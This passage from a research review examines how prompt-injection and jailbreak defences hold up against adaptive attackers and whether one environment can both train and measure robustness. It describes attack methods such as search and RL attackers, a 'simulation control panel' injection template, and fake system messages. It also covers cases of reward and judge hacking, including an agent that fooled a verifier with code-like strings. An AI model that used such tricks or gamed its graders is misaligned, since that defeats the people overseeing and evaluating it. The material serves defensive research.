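- **New wording.** The user asks for the same kind of scene in different words.
- **New strategy.** The user tries a trick that was absent from training, such as disguising the request as a programming task.
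- **New domain.** A familiar trick appears in an unfamiliar setting, such as a comment in a file that a coding agent reads.
- **New attacker.** The attack comes from a person, model or search method that the defender never trained against. A new attacker may bring any of the other kinds of novelty, and is hardest to resist if it can adapt to the finished defender.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

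The sceptics' main evidence comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. All its attacks follow one loop: propose an input, score the result, keep the best candidates and revise them. The team ran the loop in four ways:

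- **Gradients.** GCG searched for token strings. The team used it on only one defence, because it considers gradient attacks on language models unreliable.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A model without safety training attacked each task in 32 sessions of five attempts. It saw the defender's output and a score after each attempt, and GRPO updated its parameters.
- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising earlier attacks, another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and an evolutionary algorithm kept candidates that were both strong and different from one another. Each search could make up to 800 queries, but most stopped improving after 100 to 200.
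- **People.** More than 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes over 40 challenges.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best. The table gives the main results. In rows with a static rate, the tests used simulated agent tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, and the model was Gemini 2.5 Pro except in the row for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
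|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Trains the model against injections | 5% | 96% |
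| Protect AI | Guard | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Guard | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Guard | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Guard | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret task | – | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

Without any defence, static attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 30% of the time and adaptive attacks 100%, so several of these defences changed almost nothing. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of how little a static test can reveal. With no added defence, it resisted every static attack, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

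Human contestants together succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the contestants, since many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, while two others did worse than the search. Automated attackers have improved since 2025, as the results for GPT-Red and Anvil show, which worsens the outlook for these defences.

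The contest also shows why success per submission is a poor measure of a defence. With PromptGuard, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. The contest rewarded the shortest successful attack, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting variants. That is a more likely explanation for the higher rate than PromptGuard helping the attackers.

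### The defences that relied on training

Nasr and colleagues classify three defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, as training against existing attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker defeated Circuit Breakers and StruQ every time, and the search attack defeated MetaSecAlign in 96% of scenarios. The reinforcement-learning attacker usually succeeded by rewording an old strategy, imitating a system-level message.

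MetaSecAlign's results help to separate the effect of a new domain from that of a new attacker. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on template injections, without tools, so AgentDojo's tool-using tasks were a new domain. The static attack succeeded 5% of the time against MetaSecAlign and 35% of the time against ordinary Llama, which suggests that the training carried over to that domain. But the search, which could adapt, removed nearly all the benefit, succeeding 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign and 100% against Llama.

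Nasr and colleagues blame these failures on training against fixed or weak attacks. They accept that adversarial training has made image models robust when attacks were optimised against the current model during training, but only to the kinds of attack optimised. R2D2, latent adversarial training and self-play all generate attacks this way, and none of them was among the twelve defences tested. The paper is therefore strong evidence against training on a fixed collection of attacks, but much weaker evidence against self-play.

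Data Sentinel is a partial exception, because its developers trained its detector with a min-max objective. The detector is told to repeat a secret word and ignore the input, and the system treats the input as an attack if the detector fails to repeat the word. The reinforcement-learning attacker found inputs that passed this check and still made the main model do the attacker's task about as accurately as if there were no defence. These inputs redefined the labels in the user's task so that a model following the definitions did the attacker's task instead. The detector's training probably didn't cover such attacks, so the min-max guarantee didn't apply to them. The test used only two text-classification tasks, so it raises doubts about self-play but doesn't refute it.

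### What Google gained by training Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe adversarial training of Gemini 2.5, a commercial model. They used automated attackers to write thousands of injections, placed these in simulated conversations, and trained the model to ignore them and finish the user's task. To get examples of good behaviour, they gave the model an extra warning not to reveal private data, then discarded any answer that still obeyed the injection. They also used reinforcement learning.

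In the published tests, the attacker tries to make Gemini send out a user's passport number through an email or a calendar entry. Only the email tool appeared in training. The researchers reran their attacks from scratch against Gemini 2.5 and reported the best injection each method found. They measured its success on conversations it had not been optimised on, so an attack success rate (ASR) of 90% means that the same injection works in nine out of ten of those conversations.

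| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic (one model writes, another suggests improvements) | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search (adds random tokens that raise the chance of success) | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that attack success fell by about 47% on average. The table shows a fall of 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%, which is a relative reduction of slightly more than half. Gemini 2.5 became very good at ignoring random tokens, even with the unfamiliar tool. It improved less against fluent text, and TAP still found an injection that worked almost every time in the calendar. The new domain alone doesn't explain that failure, because Actor-Critic's success fell further in the calendar than in email.

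The researchers also ran a static test, replaying 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, with five tools left out of training. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They note that relying on this test alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness.

The study may understate or overstate the benefit of training. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than 2.0, and Shi and colleagues suspect that this made it more susceptible to attacks in natural language, so the training may have helped more than the table suggests. However, the test used the same methods that had produced the training data, so an attacker with different methods might have succeeded even more often.

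### People as new attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which the security firm Gray Swan tested models against human attackers on a larger scale. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models that used tools, wrote code or operated a graphical interface. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

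This 17-fold range is some of the best evidence for the proponents, because some models resisted the participants far better than others even though the participants could keep adapting. General ability explains little of the difference, since its correlation with ASR was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues attribute more of it to each developer's training methods.

We can't tell from the competition how much of that training was adversarial. Google had used adversarial training in developing Gemini 2.5, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. It was weakest when operating a graphical interface, with an ASR of 16.2% compared with 8.9% for tool use. The training that Shi and colleagues describe centred on tool calls, so the graphical tasks may have been a new domain. A version of Gemini without this training might have done even worse, but the competition didn't include one.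 MetaSecAlign 70B was also tested, and Dziemian and colleagues group it with the open models, which were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

Participants succeeded even against Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that people were running out of ideas. They also didn't need many new strategies. One template for telling the agent that it is in a simulation with a control panel worked, with minor changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

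These rates do not estimate risk in ordinary use, because participants could see the conversation before writing their attack, which few real attackers can do, and the organisers had asked for additional guards to be switched off. Participants also spread their effort unevenly. Gray Swan planned new scenarios for each later round, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026.

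### A defence outside its intended setting

Training against one threat might also leave a model more exposed to another. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter attacker called Slingshot to get a larger agent to misuse its tools. A program, rather than a language-model judge, checked whether the agent made the forbidden tool call. On 41 held-out tasks, Slingshot succeeded in 67.0% of attempts against the 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent it had trained against, compared with 1.7% for the untrained attacker.

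Nellessen and Kachman then tried Slingshot on other models without further training. It succeeded 39.2% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, but only 11.5% of the time against the Llama model that MetaSecAlign was made from. They suggest that intensive training against one kind of attack may make a model less safe in general.

Much of that gap existed before Slingshot trained the attacker. An untrained attacker with a plain prompt succeeded 20.0% of the time against MetaSecAlign and 0.4% of the time against Llama. MetaSecAlign was evidently more willing than Llama to carry out forbidden requests of any kind from this source.

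MetaSecAlign is trained to follow the user and distrust text that arrives through a separate data channel. Nellessen and Kachman put the attacker in the user's position and left the data channel unused, as they expect many developers would. Their result is a useful warning to those developers, but it gives little evidence about whether MetaSecAlign resists the injections it was trained to resist, because the attacks came from the user, whom the model had learned to follow.

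New attackers are not always stronger. Slingshot succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-5 Nano and never against Claude 3 Haiku, slightly less often than the untrained attacker did with the same goals.

### Signs of a general rule

Some defences resist attacks that were absent from their training. The continuous methods did this without training on any adversarial text, and GPT-5.6 resisted most of GPT-Red's attacks on coding tasks that were left out of its injection training.

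*AttentionSwitch* (2026) tests new strategies more directly. The method adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. After training only on plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, the defended model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes to the training data raised this only to 96.6%, and over-refusal stayed at about 10%. The result supports the idea that a defence can generalise, but counts against the claim that it does so because of training on varied attacks.

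*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) also trains without jailbreak examples, by simulating the activations that jailbreaks produce. On a Mistral 7B model, GCG scored 63.3 before the defence and 7.1 after it (lower is safer). The score rose to 12.6 when the attacker optimised against the defended model, and to 15.5 when the attacker also accounted for how the defence works. Most of the protection therefore remained when the attacker adapted. But GCG is a gradient attack, and Nasr and colleagues recommend testing with reinforcement learning, search and human attackers instead.

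Fixed disguises have become much less effective than adaptive attacks against current commercial models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from an attacking model that refined its prompts, usually in one or two steps. On the two kinds of attack run against all three models, the attack success rate was 2.7% for Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. These rates are low, but the newest model, Fable 5.1, had the highest, so robustness doesn't always improve from one release to the next.

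The four main studies test different combinations of novelty:

| Test | Wording | Strategy | Domain | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, on MetaSecAlign | New | Mostly known, though perhaps new to the model | New | New, and adapts |
| Shi and colleagues, replayed injections | New | Same methods as in training | New | Familiar, and doesn't adapt |
| Shi and colleagues, attacks run afresh | New | Same methods as in training | New for the calendar only | Familiar methods, but adapts |
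| Dziemian and colleagues | New | Mostly known | Mixed | New, and adapts |
| Nellessen and Kachman, on MetaSecAlign | New | Short commands in the style of a system instruction | New | New, but doesn't adapt to this model |

Together, these results suggest that training carries over fairly well to new wording and new domains if the attacks stay fixed, but much less well once the attacker can adapt, even when it uses familiar strategies. A good test of self-play would take a finished defender and train a strong attacker against it, using an attacker that was not used in the defender's training. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses a similar design for other defences, training a new attacker from scratch against each defended model on 15 harmful behaviours and testing it on 85 more. AI agents may also discover new attack algorithms,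 so future attackers could differ from today's in how they search as well as in what they write.

### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence that a skilled attacker can beat may still be worth having if it makes attacks take enough effort. Shi and colleagues make this argument for adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues ignored effort because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, but their data give a rough idea of it. Successful searches needed a median of 37 queries against MetaSecAlign and 14 against ordinary Llama. That is about 2.6 times as many, but still too few to deter more than a handful of attackers.

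How much a higher cost matters depends on how often the attacker can reuse the result. If finding an injection costs *C*, and the attacker sends it to *n* people and succeeds with a share *s* of them, the cost per victim is

$$\frac{C}{ns}.$$

Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash costs under $10. If a $10 injection reaches 10,000 people and works on 94.6% of them, each victim costs the attacker about a tenth of a cent. Tripling the cost of the search would raise that to about a third of a cent, which makes no practical difference. Reducing the success rate *s* to 53.6%, as training did for TAP in email, would spare about 4,100 people. A defence against reusable attacks therefore does more good by making each injection less reliable than by making it slower to find.

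The effort an attack takes matters more if the attacker has to practise on the product itself and risk detection. Attackers try to avoid this by practising on open models. Dziemian and colleagues tested how well that works by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the competition. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 but 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. People could still beat Opus 4.5, the most robust model, but they had to work on it directly. The attacks that beat it worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

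## Whether one environment can both measure and train

To attack a finished defender, a tester needs tasks for the defender, an interface through which the attacker sends inputs, and a judge. Adversarial training needs the same things, so a developer could use one environment for both. Sceptics object that a measure stops being independent once developers train on it, because a good score may then mean only that the model has learned to do well in that environment.

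### The case for sharing

Realistic tasks for AI agents take a lot of work to build, and in a shared environment that work serves both measurement and training. When a test finds a failure, the failed run is already in the format that training needs, so the developer can train on it immediately instead of rebuilding the situation elsewhere and perhaps losing the detail that made the attack work.

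Sharing an environment also makes progress easier to compare. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training and to measure the result. In one exercise, they ran GPT-Red with the same tools and scenarios against each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards and plotted its success rate against the number of attempts. Differences between the curves can't come from changes in the tasks or the attacker.

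Training can also expose faults in the measurement. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports an experiment that used its verifier, the program that decides whether an agent has completed a task, as a training reward. The agent learned to fill its outputs with strings that looked like increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language-model judge inside the verifier and made it report success. Using the verifier only for testing might never have revealed this fault. An extra check on style stopped the behavior.

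*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) looks for such faults deliberately, by alternating between attacking a verifier and repairing it. On 77 held-out tasks, the repairs cut the rate of successful cheating, as measured by the verifiers, by 22.5 percentage points. The improvement fell to 18.8 points after a separate judge removed the attempts that had solved the task honestly.

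### How training on a test weakens it

The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which only 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, and a misaligned model that fails is always a small change away from a misaligned one that passes. The arithmetic is the same for robust models.

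If a developer tries 100 methods and tests each finished model, about 9 good models and about 9 bad ones will pass, so a pass raises the chance that a model is good from 10% to 50%. If the developer instead keeps training every model to pass the test, nearly all 100 will pass, because the bad ones need only a small change. A pass then leaves the chance that a model is good close to 10%.

Advocates of a shared environment can dispute the assumption that bad models are so close to passing. That assumption is plausible for a fixed list of jailbreaks, which a model can learn to recognise, but less so for an environment with thousands of tasks and an attacker that keeps adapting. How well a shared environment still measures robustness therefore depends on what else the model can learn from it. The three main problems are that the defender learns the attacker's style, the attacker learns the judge's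 errors, and developers use the test to select models.

### The attacker's style

If an attacker usually asks for an insult as a line in a play, the defender learns to resist that framing. Testing the defender with the same attacker will then make it look more robust than it is. In Google's tests of Gemini 2.5, for example, replayed prompt injections succeeded less than half as often as new ones written with the same methods.

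OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red attacks that were stronger than those the model had trained on but in the same style. OpenAI's direct-injection tests have a similar limit, because GPT-Red wrote the attacks in five of the six benchmarks that Wallace and colleagues plot. The sixth, Tensor Trust, comes from an online game in which people wrote injections. GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on all six. The gain on Tensor Trust is the most reassuring, even though its attacks are static, because GPT-Red didn't write them.

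### The judge's errors

Judges make mistakes that matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose that 1% of attacks truly succeed, and that the judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 3% of the failures. Out of 10,000 attacks, the judge's verdicts would be:

| | Flagged as successful | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Failures | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |

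The judge reports 387 successes, an ASR of about 3.9%, and 297 of them, or 77%, are false. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the general formula. If a share *π* of attacks succeeds, and the judge flags a share *η* of successes and *φ* of failures, the share of flagged attacks that are real is

$$\frac{\pi\eta}{\pi\eta+(1-\pi)\phi}.$$

The paper arrived at it after an automated test reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. In the running example, a defender that answers "I won't write that your colleague is lazy" has refused, but a crude judge will find the insult and count the reply as a jailbreak.

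A judge that is accurate enough to evaluate a weak defender can be useless for a strong one. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared its judge with human labels on 300 conversations, and estimated that the judge counts 12% of failed attacks as successes and misses 15% of successful ones. The paper estimates that this shifts its success rates by about 2.5 percentage points. The shift is that small only if the true success rate is between about 35% and 54%, where the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If attacks on a defender succeeded 1% of the time, the same judge would report 12.7%.

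Repeated attempts make this worse. If false flags are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies has a 95% chance of flagging at least one in 100, so a defender that never misbehaved would have a measured ASR of 95% within 100 attempts.

#### What the attacker learns

If the judge's false flags were unrelated to the attack's content, they would slow training without misdirecting it. An attack with a true success rate *s* would earn an average reward of 0.03 + 0.87*s*, so the most successful attack would still earn the most. Errors can misdirect training when one kind of attack causes most of them.

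Suppose the attacker begins with the three kinds of attack in the table, which together reproduce the 1% true rate and the 3.9% reported rate. The last column uses the earlier formula for a perfectly trained attacker, with *β* = 0.04.

| Kind of attack | Share before training | Truly succeeds | Judge flags | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the insult as a line in a play | 10% | 10% | 9% | 0.5% |
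| Provokes a refusal that repeats the insult | 10% | 0% | 30% | 99% |
| Everything else | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

After training, the ASR is about 30% according to the judge, while the true rate has fallen from 1% to about 0.05%. A developer who trained the defender on these "successes" would teach it to refuse without repeating the insult. The measured ASR would then drop sharply, although only the wording of the refusals had improved.

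An error rate of 30% on one kind of reply is realistic. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o, checking answers to questions, accepted replies containing only punctuation up to 35% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with faulty verifiers, describes a verifier error triggered by the word "python" that reduced a model's true success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a similar error that occurred only half the time, presumably because honest answers brought more reward. An attacker facing a robust defender rarely succeeds honestly, so even an unreliable error can be its best source of reward, and the incentive to exploit it grows as the defender improves.

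*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured the effect in school mathematics, where the correct answers are known, by training small models to satisfy a fixed judge that had no access to those answers. With one 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. More accurate judges were fooled less by the end. The experiment shows how far a judge's score can diverge from the truth during training, though in mathematics rather than jailbreaking.

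#### Human checks on jailbreak judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) comes closer to the jailbreak case. People labelled 6,642 replies to five kinds of attack on four open models. The StrongREJECT judge had flagged all of these replies as harmful, but the people considered only 1,437 harmful. So 78% of the flags were false, almost the same share as in the worked example. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false flags.

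The paper's title refers to four other judges, which on average did only slightly better than chance on a balanced sample of these replies. This result understates how well judges do in general, because the sample included only replies convincing enough for StrongREJECT to flag, which excluded plain refusals that are easy to judge. But a trained attacker selects replies in much the same way, by repeating whatever its judge has flagged, so the result is a good reason to be cautious about using these judges as rewards.

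#### What the defender learns

A defender can also exploit a judge by giving harmful answers that the judge misses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with a commercial judge, Jev, which returns the probability that a reply is harmful. It used two other judges only for measurement, not in the reward. Before the two models were trained, Jev had confidently passed 30 of 267 replies that people had labelled harmful.

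The form of the reward made a large difference. When the reward was 1 minus the probability of harm that Jev assigned, harmful replies that Jev confidently passed became rarer in all 11 runs, according to the main measuring judge. When the researchers rounded that probability to a yes or no, such replies became more common in both Llama runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The ASR on HarmBench still fell, from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have missed the problem.

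The judges used for measurement made mistakes too. In an audit of two runs with the probability reward, people considered only 13.3% of the suspected misses harmful. Nobody audited the yes-or-no runs, so the increase in those runs may also be smaller than it looks.

### Selecting models on the test

A model can fit a test without training on it if developers try many versions and keep the one with the best score. Suppose a developer tests 50 models on 200 harmful requests, and each model's true failure rate is 5%. By luck alone, the model with the best score will typically fail on about 2% of the requests. The developer will then release a model that looks more than twice as safe as it is.

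Luck is the easier part to correct, because new questions will reveal it. Selecting too hard on one set of alignment metrics causes a more lasting problem. Models then drift in ways those metrics can't detect, according to a post that Westover and Khandelwal helped write for the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The selected models share whatever faults the test misses, and more questions of the same type won't reveal those faults.

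### The blue-teaming experiment

An experiment from November 2026 shows the promise and limits of a shared environment. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) examined whether an AI agent could improve another model's safety by repeatedly testing and retraining it. Anvil, Anthropic's automated attacker, inspired this defensive counterpart.

The agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, started with a copy of Gemma 4 12B whose tendency to refuse had been removed. It had 12 hours, one GPU and unlimited use of 338 development questions. Another 337 questions were held back until the agent had committed to a final model. Both sets came from XSTest and StrongREJECT, without the biological and medical questions. GPT-6 Luna graded every answer three times.

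In each attempt, the agent wrote example conversations and fine-tuned a fresh adapter on them, so only the lessons from earlier attempts carried over. It tried to raise a combined score that rewarded avoiding harmful help, avoiding needless refusals, giving valid reasons, helping within permitted limits and choosing the right kind of response. Whatever its score, a model didn't qualify if it gave more harmful help than the starting model or if its refusal rate on harmless requests was over five percentage points higher. The agent chose candidate C53, trained on 1,098 distinct conversations. The table gives the held-out results.

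| Held-out measure | Official Gemma | Starting model | C53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 79.52 | 45.51 | 93.30 |
| Harmful help | 26 of 663 grades (3.9%) | 470 (70.9%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 8 of 348 grades (2.3%) | 0 | 25 (7.2%) |

C53 gave less harmful help than Google's official model, a good result for 12 hours of unsupervised work. Skye and Eam plot the development scores without listing them, but the limit on refusals gives some idea of how they differed from the held-out scores. C53 must have met that limit on the development questions to be eligible, but it exceeded the limit on the held-out ones. Picking the best of many candidates would tend to produce such a gap, because some meet the limit by luck. Chance in the held-out set, which had only 116 harmless questions, could also produce it.

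The held-out questions were a weak test of generalisation because they came from the same two benchmarks as the development questions, and the same model graded both sets. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues argue in *We Need To Talk About Random Splits* that random splits give overly optimistic estimates of performance on new data. Both benchmarks are also public, so the agent may have known some of the held-out questions from its own training. Nobody attacked C53, so the experiment shows that an agent can restore refusals to plain harmful requests, but not that the resulting model resists jailbreaks.

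Skye and Eam acknowledge that a high score can come from exploiting the measure. They recommend human review and testing on unseen kinds of scenarios and on other models.

### Keeping a shared environment informative

A developer can use the same software to run tasks for both training and testing, and still reserve some of the contents for testing. The table lists the main ways to do this.

| Kept separate | What it catches | What it misses |
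|---|---|---|
| Attackers | A defender that has learned one attacker's style | Faults in a judge that both attackers use |
| Domains | Rules that work only with familiar tools or tasks | The attacker's style, which it takes into the new domain |
| Judges | Attacks and answers that exploit the training judge | Errors that the judges have in common |
| Human tests | Strategies that automated attackers don't try, and false verdicts | Failures too rare for people to find in the time they have |
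| Outside evaluators | The developer's own blind spots and choice of tests | Whatever their access, time or expertise doesn't cover |

A held-out attacker should differ from the training attacker in its starting model and search method, since two copies of the same model will probably attack in similar ways. It also has to adapt to the finished defender, because otherwise it is only another static test.

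It is easy to measure an attacker with a different judge from the one used to train it, and some attack studies already do. Tan and colleagues rewarded TriPlay-RL's attacker with the judge they were training but measured its success with GPT-5.2. Beutel and colleagues rewarded their jailbreak attacker for meeting written criteria but scored it with OpenAI's Moderation API, a content classifier. One of the methods they compared it with had trained on that classifier, which gave that method an advantage in the test.

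But another judge is only partly independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. In the audit by Lee and colleagues, people identified ten harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them. Held-out judges can also disagree with each other. Lee and colleagues trained Llama with WildGuard, which had also supplied Self-RedTeam's rewards. By one held-out judge's labels, the rate of harmful replies that WildGuard missed doubled to 2.0% in one of two runs. Most of these replies began with a refusal and then gave the forbidden content. The other judge labelled few of them unsafe, and its labels showed no increase.

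Sometimes a developer can avoid relying on a judge. Nellessen and Kachman used a program to check for the forbidden tool call. A language model gave the attacker extra reward for coherent strategies, which raised the attacker's success on held-out tasks by 8.5 percentage points, but only the program determined whether an attack succeeded. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) similarly checks whether a leaked reply contains the specific private value the attacker was after. Such checks can detect stolen passwords and altered prices, but they can't determine whether an explanation gives real help with a weapon. GPT-Red's attackers also found ambiguous cases even in simple rules.

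People can read the replies as well as write the attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited the scoring. Reading every reply is impractical in a large test, but when successes are rare, the judge flags few replies as harmful, and those few contain most of the false verdicts that inflate the ASR. People also need to read a sample of the unflagged replies to estimate how much harm the judge misses. Human labels are imperfect too. In the audit by Lee and colleagues, the two annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

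Outside evaluators can find flaws that all of a developer's own tests missed, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. Evaluators are most useful if they choose the attacks and the judge themselves and can publish the results, since a developer who controls those choices can still pick a favourable test.

All these separations weaken with use. Once developers change the model in response to a held-out result, the test has begun to guide training, even if none of its attacks enter the training data. *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* discusses a similar habit, adjusting prompts to improve test scores. It recommends tuning on a separate validation set, reporting how the tuning was done, and using test sets that are truly hidden.

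In a shared environment, a developer can move each used test into training and replace it with a new one. Much of the case for sharing still holds, because every failure eventually becomes training data. But scores on successive tests are no longer comparable, so the developer also has to run the older models on each new test.
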